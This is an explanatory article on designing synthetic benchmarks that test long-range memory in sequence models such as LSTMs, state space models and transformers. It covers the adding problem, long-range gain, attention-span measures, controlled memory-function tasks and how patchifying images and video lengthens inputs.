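# Designing synthetic benchmarks for long-range reasoning in sequence models

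## Sequence models, and why long-range tests are built artificially

A sequence model is a neural network that reads an ordered list of inputs and predicts something from it, such as the next item or a label for the whole list. Language models are the best-known kind, but similar networks also process sound, DNA, images and video. A long-range benchmark tests whether such a model can use information that appeared far back in its input. Researchers often build these benchmarks from artificial material, such as random numbers or invented biographies, because it is hard to tell which part of a natural input a model has used.

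### Tokens, and how a model carries them forward

The items in the list are tokens. A token in text is usually a word piece of a few characters, but tokens can also be single bytes, pixels or small image patches. The sequence length, L, is the number of tokens, so it depends on how the designer splits the input. According to *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a blog essay from the research group Goomba Lab, word pieces shorten text about fivefold compared with single characters. A 10,000-character article is therefore about 2,000 tokens long when split into word pieces and 10,000 when split into characters.

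To answer a question at the end of the list, a model needs some record of what came before. A recurrent model keeps that record in a state, a block of numbers of fixed size, and rewrites it after every token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and hₜ is the state after reading it. Anything the model later needs from the first token must be preserved through every update in between. Training is also difficult, because calculating how a small change in an early state would alter the final error involves multiplying together one factor per step. If each factor is 0.99, the signal from 750 steps back shrinks to about 0.0005 of its size; if each is 1.01, it grows about 1,700-fold. These effects are called vanishing and exploding gradients. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent model from 1997, eases the problem with memory cells whose gates control when a value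 enters, when it fades and when it affects the output.

A state space model (SSM) is a recurrent model with a linear update:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Two consecutive linear updates can be combined into one, so a computer can group the steps and process a long training input in parallel. In Mamba-2, a widely used SSM, Aₜ reduces to a single number αₜ between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Mamba-3*). Each step multiplies an old token's contribution to the state by αₜ. If αₜ stays at 0.99, that contribution halves about every 69 tokens, so to retain a fact across thousands of tokens, the model must learn to keep αₜ very close to 1 while it processes irrelevant ones.

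A transformer's attention layers store two vectors for each token, a key and a value, rather than compressing the sequence. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with every stored key, turns the matches into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Token 10,000 can therefore access token 1 as directly as it accesses token 9,999. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that such short paths make distant dependencies easier to learn. However, storing all the vectors and comparing each new token with them takes more memory and time.

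| One layer of the model | Memory of the past | Time to process L tokens | Parallel training | Steps from first token to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrent (LSTM) | fixed | grows with L | no | about L |
| SSM | fixed | grows with L | yes | about L |
| Transformer, full attention | grows with L | grows with L² | yes | 1 |

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) measured the memory use and speed of an ordinary transformer during training in *Long Range Arena*, a suite of tests with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Lengthening the input from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens raised peak memory from 0.85 to 9.48 gigabytes and cut training speed from 8.1 to 1.4 steps per second.

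Many large models now combine the two kinds of memory. In Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model, 8 layers use attention and 24 use a linear recurrent update. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, reports that the attention layers store 16,384 numbers per token, while the recurrent layers store about 12.6 million in total, regardless of input length. The two stores are the same size at 768 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens the attention store is about 130 times as large as the recurrent one.

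These designs fail in different ways. A fixed-size state can lose a detail before it is needed. This is one reason transformers copy long inputs better than SSMs, as *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) found. A transformer still has the detail but must learn to pick it out from everything else stored.

### The adding problem

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the inventors of the LSTM, posed the adding problem in 1997. In the form that later papers use, the model reads a list of L pairs. The first member of each pair is a random number between 0 and 1. The second is a mark, equal to 1 for exactly two pairs and 0 for all the others. One mark falls somewhere in the first half of the list and the other somewhere in the second half. After the last pair the model must output the sum of the two marked numbers. With eight pairs:

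| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is the sum of the two marked numbers, 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the other six numbers are noise. The dependency distance is the number of tokens between a piece of evidence and the point where the answer is due. For the first marked number, this distance is always at least half the length of the list, so the designer can increase it by making the list longer.

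A model that ignores the list can guess 1, the average sum. If the marked numbers are a and b, the error of that guess is a + b − 1, or (a − ½) + (b − ½). Each number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so (a − ½)² and (b − ½)² each average 1/12. The two numbers are independent, so the cross term averages to zero and the mean squared error is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, about 0.167. No other constant does better, and neither does any rule based only on the unmarked numbers, since they carry no information about the sum. If a model's mean squared error on fresh examples is reliably below 1/6, it has used the marked numbers.

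A model that beats the baseline may still have used only one of the two marked numbers. If it finds a and misses b, it can answer a + ½, which gives an error of 1/12, about 0.083, half the baseline. Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, found an LSTM that did nearly this on lists of 750 numbers. It beat the baseline, but its output had a correlation of 0.991 with the first marked number. The true sum has a correlation of only about 0.71 with either number, so the LSTM's output depended almost entirely on the first. A model can be said to solve the task only when its error approaches zero.

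Even on a task as clean as the adding problem, the outcome depends on how the network is trained. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, started a simple recurrent network with weights that copy the state forward unchanged, and it learned the task on lists of length 300. Arjovsky and colleagues tried the same kind of network and could not get its error below the baseline even at length 100. They attributed the difference mainly to the training algorithm and its much higher learning rate. Researchers still use the adding problem, and *ParaRNN* (2026) reports results for new recurrent designs at lengths 100 and 500.

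The next tests used real images. Le and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and fed each image to the network one pixel at a time, asking for the digit only after all 784 pixels. They also ran a harder version that shuffles the pixels of every image in the same random order, so that neighbouring pixels of a pen stroke end up far apart in the sequence. Arjovsky and colleagues compared an LSTM with a network of their own whose update neither shrinks nor amplifies the state. The LSTM was more accurate when the pixels were in normal order (98.2% against 95.1%) but less accurate when they were shuffled (88% against 91.4%). The reversal suggests that part of the LSTM's lead came from structure among nearby pixels.

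Unlike the adding problem, digit recognition doesn't let the benchmark's designer choose where the evidence appears in the input. Its results are also no more robust to training choices. Arjovsky and colleagues trained an LSTM to 98.2% accuracy, while Le and colleagues' LSTM had reached only 66% on the same task earlier that year.

### Why designers generate the data

The designer of a generated task knows the right answer to every example and where the evidence for it lies. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Numerical Investigation of Sequence Modeling Theory using Controllable Memory Functions* that one model can beat another on real data without it being clear which property of the data made the difference. In one of their own tasks, the correct output at each moment depends only on the input a chosen number of steps earlier, and that number is the only adjustable setting. As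 they increased it, the error of an LSTM and of an SSM climbed quickly, while that of a convolutional network, which combines inputs at widening intervals, stayed roughly level. Since only the distance changed, it is the natural explanation for the rising errors.

Generated examples also never run out. Le and colleagues generated 100,000 training lists for the adding problem and could as easily have generated a million. On the image task of the Long Range Arena, which uses a fixed dataset, Tay and colleagues found that most models could fit the training images but did much worse on the test images. A low score there may reflect too few examples as much as trouble with long inputs.

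Language models can also answer some questions from what they learned in training. For example, a model can correctly say where Marie Curie was born without reading the passage it was given. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) avoids this by asking for the randomly chosen birth years of people with random names, so the answer appears only in the input.

Single-skill tasks can also distinguish between designs that ordinary benchmarks cannot tell apart. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) looks at models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text. At that scale, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 percentage points, as much as many reported improvements. On a synthetic task, one design may score 90% and another 5%. Allen-Zhu compares such tasks to the frictionless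 planes of physics, which show a principle by removing everything that obscures it.

Results on a synthetic task may not predict how well a model will do on a particular real one, because the task may not resemble anything people use a model for. Arjovsky and colleagues describe their tasks as "especially created to be pathologically hard", and one of them is to add two marked numbers out of 750, which few people need to do. A model may therefore fail in a situation that never comes up in practice.

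A success can also mislead if it depends on the test's artificiality. In one popular test, a language model must report a "special magic number" announced in a single odd sentence hidden in a long text. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, some 8-billion-parameter models built only from linear recurrent layers got this right every time at 8,000 tokens. But no such model scored above 68.2% when the fact was an ordinary birth year in 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The odd sentence is easier for a model to keep because it stands out, unlike the birth year.

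### Two ways of using a test

Researchers use synthetic tests in two settings. In one, they compare architectures by training small models on the task itself, starting from random weights. Examples include the adding problem and the Long Range Arena, which rules pretraining out of scope. The networks can be tiny. Those that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the adding problem had between about 9,000 and 60,000 parameters. The score shows how well an architecture picks up the skill from a given number of examples. Allen-Zhu stresses that a failure in this setting means the architecture learned too slowly for a fixed training budget, and does not prove that it could never learn the task.

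In the other setting, the model has already been trained on a large body of general text, and the researcher puts the task into its prompt without changing the weights. The score depends on whether general training happened to produce the skill and whether the model interpreted the question correctly.

Allen-Zhu's birth-year test is of this second kind. Five sentences each state one person's birth year, and the model must give the first person's, so guessing among the five would score 20%. In the control, which has nothing else in the prompt, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the models built from linear recurrent layers fell to between 72% and 98%. Since every model could answer the short version, the added text caused the drop.

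Scores from the two settings are not comparable, as a harder version of the test shows. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then introduces three more people by saying that each was born in the same year as someone already mentioned. The model must complete a sentence giving the birth year of one of the added people, without writing out intermediate steps. Guessing scores 33.3%. Even after general training on a trillion tokens, no model of up to 8 billion parameters reliably beat that, although the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the prompt held no other text. Yet in the small-model setting, transformers with under 100 million parameters learned to follow chains of stated links almost perfectly. Those transformers had an added layer that mixes neighbouring tokens, and the two tasks differ in form, but both require a model to connect one stated fact to another.

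The small models' higher scores don't show that they reason better, because they had trained on many examples of exactly this skill, while the large models had only the examples that happen to occur in web text. A prompted model may score low because of its architecture, gaps in its training text, or the wording of the prompt. When small models train on the same examples for the same number of steps, the training text and wording are the same for all of them, so the remaining explanations for a low score are the architecture and how well it suits the chosen training settings.

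## What it means for an answer to depend on distant context

A low score on a long-range benchmark is evidence of poor memory only if the task requires memory, and a long input doesn't guarantee that it does. For example, a 4,000-character film review may end with "a complete waste of two hours", and a model can label it negative from that line alone. Before comparing models, a designer has to establish how much the answer depends on distant tokens.

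### Length, distance, number and steps

It is easy to confuse four properties of a task. For the adding problem with 1,000 pairs they are:

| Property | What it counts | Adding problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | tokens in the input | 1,000 |
| Dependency distance | tokens between a piece of evidence and the answer | 500 to 999 for the first marked number |
| Relevant tokens | tokens whose content goes into the answer | 2 |
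| Combining steps | operations that must follow one another | 1 addition |

Making the list longer increases the sequence length and the dependency distance but doesn't change the other two properties. In many tasks all four increase together, so it is unclear which of them caused a drop in score. Some recent tests vary one property while holding others fixed.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine language models on inputs of about 32,000 tokens. Each input contained ten relevant items, such as the rows of a large table that match a query. The researchers varied the spacing in 16 levels, from ten adjacent items to ten spread evenly across the input. On the table task and on a search through Wikipedia articles, the share of relevant items that the models found fell sharply as the items first moved apart,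 then more slowly as the spacing grew. On a programming task, scores varied by 20 to 30% with the spacing. The researchers held the input length and the number of relevant items constant, so neither can explain these differences. They also randomised the first item's position to keep it from driving the result. When an answer depends on several items, the distances between them can matter as much as their distance from the answer.

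The number of relevant tokens can vary independently too. Mahalunkar and Kelleher (2019), in *Multi-Element Long Distance Dependencies*, generated strings from formal languages that forbid certain symbols from occurring in a certain order, however far apart. A two-symbol rule might forbid any b after an a, while a three-symbol rule might forbid any c after a b that follows an a. To check the longer rule, a model has to remember how much of the pattern has already occurred, even if the distances are the same. Mahalunkar and Kelleher concluded from the statistics of the strings that the number of interacting symbols is an important characteristic of a dependency, alongside its length.

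*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses two tasks to vary the number of steps without changing the input length. One is Rule 110, which rewrites a row of bits in rounds, setting each bit according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The model must predict the row after t rounds, and nobody knows an efficient general way to skip the intermediate ones. The other is Depo, Allen-Zhu's task of following k stated links, listed in shuffled order, from a starting point. Raising t or k adds steps, but raising t also makes more of the input relevant, because after t rounds of Rule 110 a bit can depend on up to 2t + 1 of the starting bits. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gives language models arithmetic procedures to carry out, and separately varies the length of the procedure and how far back a step may refer to an earlier result.

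### Long-range gain

None of these properties says whether a model could do well without the distant tokens. A more direct measure compares the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the whole input to the best it could reach with only the last k tokens:

G(k) = A(whole input) − A(last k tokens)

This difference is the long-range gain at k, written G(k). The best predictor always picks the most probable answer given the tokens available to it, so A(last k tokens) is the probability of that answer, averaged over all the inputs the task generates. The gain depends on the task and how its examples are generated, not on any particular model. If G(100) is zero, a model that uses only the last 100 tokens can match the best possible score.

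Jiahao Jiang (2026), in *Memory Prediction Excess*, studies a closely related measure for predicting the next item of a random sequence. He measures how much the last k items can raise accuracy above the answer prior, the score from always giving the most common answer. He proves that this improvement never shrinks as k grows, so long-range gain never rises with k, and it reaches zero when k covers the whole input. If each item depends only on the m items before it, the gain is already zero at k = m. A claim that a task is "long-range" therefore needs to specify k.

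Four toy tasks show how much the gain can differ between inputs of the same length. In each, the model reads about 1,000 random symbols and then answers one question. The table gives the best possible accuracy when the model has only the last 100 symbols. With the whole input, that accuracy is 100% on all four tasks.

| Question | Best accuracy from the last 100 | Long-range gain | Chance that changing the first symbol changes the answer |
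|---|---|---|---|
| What was the first digit? | 10% | 90 points | 100% |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 50% | 50 points | 100% |
| Are there more 1s or 0s? | about 60% | about 40 points | about 2.5% |
| What is the largest digit? | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Recalling the first digit of a sequence depends on one token, at the greatest possible distance. The last 100 digits carry no information about it, so a model that sees only those digits can do no better than guess among ten.

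The answer to the second task, the parity of a string of bits, depends on every bit. A single missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, and it decides the answer, so accuracy is 50% whether a model lacks 900 bits or one. A model that reads the bits in order can solve the task with a single bit of memory that it flips at every 1. Some architectures still have trouble learning parity even on short inputs, so a low score doesn't prove that distance was the cause.

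For the majority task, take 1,001 bits to avoid ties. The best guess from the last 100 is whichever value is more common among them. To find how often that guess is right, count each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, and compare the total over the visible bits with the total over all the bits. Both totals are approximately normally distributed. Their correlation is √r, where r is the fraction of bits that the model sees. Two such totals have the same sign with probability

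1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

This is about 0.60 for r = 0.1, 0.75 for r = 0.5, and only 0.90 for r = 0.9. The last 100 bits are a sample of the whole, so they predict the result as a small opinion poll predicts an election.

The largest of 1,000 random digits depends on every digit by definition, but a model doesn't need to read any of them to answer correctly. The chance that the input contains no 9 is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶, so a model that always answers "9" will almost always be right.

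A designer can fix the maximum task without changing the question by drawing the input numbers from a range so large that no two are likely to be equal. The largest then falls among the last 100 a tenth of the time, so a model that sees only those 100 can do little better than 10%. The long-range gain rises from almost nothing to about 90 points.

The raw gain can mislead when tasks have different numbers of possible answers. Guessing scores 50% on parity and on the majority task, which leaves at most 50 points to gain. The gain is all 50 points on parity and about four fifths of that on the majority task. Jiahao Jiang makes a similar adjustment, dividing by the largest improvement possible given the answer prior.

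### Why average prediction scores hide distant evidence

Researchers often evaluate sequence models by their average error in predicting each next token. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that a predictor with a short window can do well on this measure even when the data has very long dependencies. Their result uses the mutual information between past and future, which is the number of bits the past reveals about everything still to come. If this is at most I bits, the best predictor that uses only the last ℓ observations has an average error at most I/ℓ bits per observation higher than that of an ideal predictor that uses the entire past.

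For example, suppose a process with 1,024 hidden states generates the sequence. The past can reveal at most which state the process is in, which is 10 bits, so a window of 100 observations brings the average error down to 0.1 bits or less. This works because an observation that the short-window predictor predicts badly reveals something about the past that the predictor lacked, and that observation then stays in the window for a while. Sharan and colleagues give the case of a process that repeats one fixed string of n bits forever. Each bit recurs exactly n steps later, but someone who knows the string can find the current position in the loop from a short recent stretch and needs nothing older.

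*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) finds that in ordinary text, the last 32 to 96 tokens are enough for a language model to predict the next token confidently in about 80 to 90% of cases. The pattern holds even in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. If distant context decides only one token in a hundred, a model that gets all such tokens wrong loses just one percentage point of average accuracy.

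Sharan and colleagues concluded that average error is a poor measure where long dependencies matter, and suggested scoring only selected points in the sequence. A benchmark with one question at the end of each input does this. But its average score across examples can still be a poor measure if most of the questions can be answered easily from nearby tokens and only a few require distant ones.

### Testing a task and testing a model

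A designer can calculate the long-range gain for a toy task, but has to estimate it experimentally for most others. The simplest experiment is to train a new model on only the last k tokens and compare its score with that of a model trained on the full context. If the short-window model matches the best known score, a model doesn't need distant context to reach that score. A poor result is weaker evidence, because a better short-window model might still do well. Only an argument about how the data is generated, such as the one for parity, can rule that out.

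Shortening the input to a model that has already learned the task instead tests which tokens that model uses. However, the shortened input may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could lower the score.

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on distant context by altering an early token so that the correct answer changes, then checking whether the model's answer changes to match. With generated data, the new correct answer is easy to compute. On the adding problem, raising either marked number by 0.2 should raise the output by 0.2. The LSTM that Arjovsky and colleagues trained, whose output followed the first number almost perfectly, would have passed this test for the first number and failed it for the second.

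A designer can include pairs of inputs that have the same last k tokens but different correct answers. A model restricted to those tokens must give the same answer to both inputs, so it gets at most one right. If the test consists entirely of such pairs, no such model can score above 50%, whatever other clues the last k tokens contain.

However, changing a single token can miss a dependence spread across many tokens. In the majority task, flipping the first bit changes the answer only if the other 1,000 bits split evenly, which happens about 2.5% of the time. Together, the early bits still matter a great deal, as the 40-point gain shows. For tasks like this, the researcher has to change many early tokens at once or pick examples that are close to a tie.

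Another method keeps the whole input but limits the model's receptive field, which is the range of tokens that can influence one of its outputs. Each layer of a convolutional network combines only nearby positions, so six layers that each reach 30 tokens to either side together reach 180. If such a network scores well on inputs of several thousand tokens, the task may not require relating distant tokens. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) used networks of this kind in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* to question how much of that benchmark is long-range.

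Unlike a network given a shortened input, one with a capped receptive field can still use information from the entire sequence if it averages its local outputs over all positions before choosing a label, as many networks do. Even a network whose receptive field is a single token can solve the majority task by scoring each bit, averaging the scores and checking whether the average is above one half. The task has a large long-range gain, but the network never needs to compare two distant bits directly. Cutting the input therefore tests only whether distant tokens matter, and designers can cap the receptive field to test whether the model must relate those tokens to one another.

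### Attention distance

Attention weights seem to offer a shortcut, because they record how strongly each token draws on every other. Tay and colleagues used them to argue that the tasks in the Long Range Arena are long-range. They defined a "required attention span" as the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. For one attention module and one input of L tokens, in symbols:

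span = (1/L) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |i − j|

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and the weights for each i add up to 1. Tay and colleagues took their best ordinary transformer for each task and averaged the span over all its attention modules and 1,000 validation examples. They found high spans on every task and concluded that a transformer has to go beyond combining local information.

A module that attends equally to every token also has a high span. If every weight is 1/L, the formula gives (L² − 1)/(3L), which is about L/3, or 341 for 1,024 tokens. This is also the average distance between two random points on a line of length L. A module that has learned nothing about where to attend can therefore have a much higher span than one that has learned to find one relevant token nearby.

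Measurements on other transformers suggest that this matters in practice. *Long-Span Summarization via Local Attention and Content Selection* (2021) computed the same average for BART, a transformer pretrained on text and used for summarising, with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. With random weights, the model had an average distance just below the value for uniform attention. After pretraining, most layers had shorter average distances, around 250 to 350 tokens. Pretraining had made attention more local, but a reader who saw only the trained model's figures might take them as evidence of long-range processing. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) found that, in another transformer, many modules in the first two layers spread their attention widely, which may explain why those layers had greater average distances than the next three. One later module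 had the greatest average distance of all, 14.2 tokens, but concentrated its attention on few tokens. Reporting how concentrated the attention is, alongside the distance, would distinguish the two cases.

A task can depend on distant context even if each layer of the model that solves it has a short attention span, because a stack of layers that each attend 200 tokens back can carry information much further than 200 tokens.

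Tay and colleagues noted in a footnote that the measure mainly indicates differences between tasks for a reasonably strong model, and that "a better model might only need to attend to shorter ranges". This is plausible, since their transformer did little better than guessing on one of the two-way tasks. The span describes what a particular trained model did, so calling it "required" is an overstatement.

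### Tasks that set the dependence directly

Instead of measuring dependence afterwards, a designer can choose it in advance. Jiang and colleagues, who criticise the Long Range Arena for offering little control over its tasks, generate a target output at every moment as a weighted sum of past inputs:

y(t) = Σₛ ρ(s) x(t − s)

The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the memory function ρ(s) is the weight on the input from s steps earlier. A nonlinear function can also be applied before and after the sum. The experiments use four kinds of memory function, each with one adjustable strength, and train models of fixed size as that strength increases. The impulse function gives the task described earlier, in which the output depends on a single input a chosen number of steps back. That distance can be at most half the length of the input sequence.

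| Memory function | What increases with the strength | Error of the LSTM and the SSM | Error of the convolutional network and the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | weight on older inputs | stays low | rises |
| Polynomial decay | weight on older inputs | rises | rises |
| Impulse | distance of the one relevant input | rises quickly | roughly level |
| Airy (a wave that moves outward) | number of inputs with substantial weight | – | rises |

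These results separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of relevant tokens. The transformer's error hardly changes as a single relevant input moves further away, but it rises as the weight spreads over more inputs. The recurrent models handle many relevant inputs when the weights fade exponentially, as the influence of old tokens does in their state. A single distant input doesn't fit that pattern, because the model must keep it at full strength while ignoring everything nearer.

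Some results also depend on training. On the impulse task, the convolutional network reached much lower errors from some random starting weights than from others. Jiang and colleagues attribute the network's fluctuations on this task to difficulty in training rather than to a limit on what it can represent.

For targets of this kind, a designer can calculate how much error a short window leaves. Suppose the inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, and the target is their weighted sum. A predictor that sees only the last k inputs then has an error equal to the share of the squared weights that lies beyond k. For an impulse at distance 500, a window of 100 inputs leaves an error of 100%. For a polynomial function with weights 1/(1 + s)², a window of 10 inputs leaves an error of only about 0.03%. The polynomial weights never reach zero, so the target formally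 depends on the whole past, but inputs more than a few steps back add almost nothing to the prediction. The function does decay slowly compared with an exponential of the same total weight, which is about 100 times smaller ten steps back, but this doesn't make the task long-range in the sense of a large gain.

Other generators control dependence through statistics. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sets how fast the mutual information between two tokens falls with distance, and how the information between two stretches of the sequence grows with their length. The second setting matters because Sharan and colleagues showed that a fixed window suffices for a given average error if the information that the past holds about the future stays constant as the sequence grows. If that information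 keeps growing, their guarantee requires longer and longer windows. In early tests, models that did well with constant information could struggle when it grew in proportion to length. The Long-Range Ising Model benchmark, on which *NearFormer* (2026) tests its models, is a similar design based on physics. Its input is a grid of spins, tiny magnets that point up or down. The physical model fixes the maximum distance at which two spins can affect each other, and the target provably depends on distant spins.

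The widest survey of this kind is Qi's *A Controlled Benchmark for Lag-Structured Dependency Motifs* (2026), which generated 1,021 tasks in eight families, each defined by a set of weights on past inputs. Qi summarises each task with four numbers: how many lags carry weight, how much of the weight sits in a peak, how much lies in the distant tail, and how widely it spreads. Qi compared four small models on the tasks, two with attention (one full, one restricted to a sliding window) and two state-space models.

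The best two models had nearly equal average scores across all the tasks, 0.659 and 0.657, but the winner differed sharply from family to family. The near-tie therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a designer could make either model the overall winner by adding more tasks from one family. Using Qi's four numbers to find similar tasks, and choosing the model that had won on them, predicted the winner on a new task 66.7% of the time. This was more accurate than always choosing the same model or choosing by family, but it was wrong on one task in three, so the four numbers leave out something that matters. The winners were fairly stable across retraining. When Qi retrained the models from three random starts, the same model won on 97.5% of the tasks in a selected group where the original margin had been medium or large.

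In both Jiang and colleagues' tasks and Qi's main set, the weight on an input depends only on how long ago it appeared. A model can learn once that the input from 40 steps back matters and apply this to every example. The adding problem is harder because the marks are in different places in each list and the model must find them. Most reading is also harder, because the content of a question determines which earlier sentence is relevant. Qi came closer to this with two further tasks in which a query affects which inputs count. The models' relative strengths shifted on these tasks, but the shift was interpretable and the pattern found in the main set did not immediately break down.

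## Ways to lengthen an input, from single pixels to image patches

A designer can lengthen the adding problem by generating more random numbers. For a text, an image or a video, the options include cutting the same material into smaller pieces and adding irrelevant material. All of these methods increase the sequence length, and usually the dependency distance, but they differ in what else the model must do.

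| Way to lengthen the input | Number of events | Extra demand on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finer units (bytes, pixels) | same | build words or shapes from smaller pieces |
| Patchification | same | reassemble objects that span several tokens |
| Irrelevant filler | same | recognise the filler and ignore it |
| Slower playback | same | treat repeated frames as one event |
| More events or time steps | usually more | store and combine more evidence |

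### Bytes for words, pixels for images

The Long Range Arena includes film reviews that the model reads one byte at a time. Tay and colleagues chose bytes "in order to simulate a longer input sequence". They note that models without pretraining reach accuracies in the high 80s when they read such reviews as words, but the same models score in the mid 60s when they read them as characters. Changing the unit therefore lowers accuracy by about 20 points. Some of that loss may come from carrying evidence across more tokens, and some from having to learn words letter by letter from the benchmark's own training reviews, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

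Splitting a text into smaller units also doesn't make the answer depend on an earlier part of the text. If the last 20 words of a review are enough to predict its label, so are the last 120 or so bytes.

The usual method for images is to flatten them, reading the pixels row by row into one long list. In an image S pixels wide, the pixel in row r and column c (counting from zero) lands at position r·S + c. Vertical neighbors therefore end up S tokens apart, while horizontal neighbors stay adjacent.

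| Image | Tokens | Distance between horizontal neighbours | Distance between vertical neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 1 | 32 |
| 128×128 | 16,384 | 1 | 128 |
| 256×256 | 65,536 | 1 | 256 |

Doubling the side of an image quadruples the sequence length, which makes resolution a convenient control. The Long Range Arena includes the same connected-dots task at 32×32 (Pathfinder) and 128×128 (Path-X). *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses* (2018) used photographs of dogs to get sequences of 1,600 to 16,384 pixels. With photographs, however, increasing the resolution adds detail as well as length.

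Much of the distance between pixels in a flattened image comes from the reading order. A two-dimensional network treats the pixel above as a neighbour, while a sequence model has to learn that it lies exactly one row-width back. The row breaks may not be marked either. In the 2018 experiments on handwritten digits, no symbol separated the rows, so the last pixel of one row came directly before the first pixel of the next, which lies on the opposite edge of the image.

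*Modelling Long Range Dependencies in ND* (2023) measured how flattening images affects performance. It tested one convolutional design, which can combine pixels at any distance, on flattened and two-dimensional versions of two Long Range Arena tasks. Keeping the images two-dimensional raised accuracy from 88.90% to 91.12% on image classification and from 91.51% to 96.00% on Pathfinder, and training converged faster. On flattened images, the network learned very large filters with a repeating pattern. These filters did combine distant tokens, but largely ones that had been close together in the original image.

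The reading order matters more for some architectures than for others. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the same photographs, changing only the order of the image patches, in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*. A transformer with full attention scored about 37.5% whatever the order, because it can compare any two patches directly and learns a label for each position. Transformer-XL, which reads a sequence in segments and carries a memory from one to the next, gained 1.92 percentage points when it read by columns instead of rows and lost 6.43 when it read in a spiral. Mamba, an SSM, did worse with every order other than rows or columns. No order was best for all models, so a ranking on flattened images depends partly on the order chosen.

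Although the distance is artificial, the sequence model still has to combine tokens 32 or 128 positions apart to detect a vertical line. But the offset is the same in every image, as in the tasks with fixed memory functions, so flattened images are a weak test of whether a model can find evidence whose position varies.

### The arithmetic of patchification

Patchification cuts each image into non-overlapping tiles and feeds the tiles to the model one after another. If a video has N frames and the designer cuts each into a grid of P by P patches, the sequence length is

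L = N·P²

Suppose the evidence is in a frame k frames before the last, in the i-th patch of that frame, and the answer is due after the final patch. The rest of that frame contributes P² − i tokens and the k later frames contribute k·P², so the dependency distance is

k·P² + (P² − i)

This is roughly k·P², and always less than (k + 1)·P². The next table is for a video of 20 frames, each 64×64 pixels, with one event per frame. The last column gives the number of patches that contain part of a 12×12-pixel square object. This number depends on how the object lies across the grid.

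| Grid | Patch width in pixels | Tokens | Distance to an event 15 frames before the last | Patches showing part of the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 64 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| 4×4 | 16 | 320 | 240–255 | 1–4 |
| 8×8 | 8 | 1,280 | 960–1,023 | 4–9 |
| 16×16 | 4 | 5,120 | 3,840–4,095 | 9–16 |

The number of events is 20 in every row. The long-range gain also stays the same if the window is scaled to match. The last k·P² tokens contain exactly the last k frames, so the gain at k·P² tokens on the patchified task equals the gain at k frames on the original. If a model can solve the original task from the last two frames, it can still do so however many patches each frame is split into.

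Here P counts patches per side, so a larger P means a longer input. Vision papers often use P for the width of a patch in pixels, as *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023) does, and then a larger P means a shorter input. *Slot State Space Models* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calls its P a "patch size", but its formula for the length only works if P counts patches per side.

### Memory stress or jigsaw puzzle

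Cutting each frame into more patches can be seen as a well-controlled way to stress a model's memory and computation, because the events stay the same while the model has to carry each one across many more tokens. It also requires no new videos or labels. For an SSM layer to keep half of an old contribution over 15 frames, its decay factor α must average about 0.955 with one token per frame, 0.9971 with 16 tokens, and 0.99982 with 256. For a transformer with full attention, going from a 4×4 to a 16×16 grid multiplies the number of tokens by 16 and the number of comparisons by 256.

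In Blinking Color Balls, a task about balls that change colour, Jiang, Deng and colleagues split each frame into patches, which turns a few frames into as many as 2,560 tokens. They say they did this "intentionally to construct long sequences" and that their own model doesn't otherwise need its input split into patches.

Another view is that such a test measures how well a model puts a picture back together. Jiang, Deng and colleagues point out that models must identify the balls from partial views. On a 16×16 grid, a piece of an object and the piece directly below it are 16 tokens apart, with other parts of the scene in between. A model may fail because it never identified which ball changed colour, even if it could have retained the colour indefinitely.

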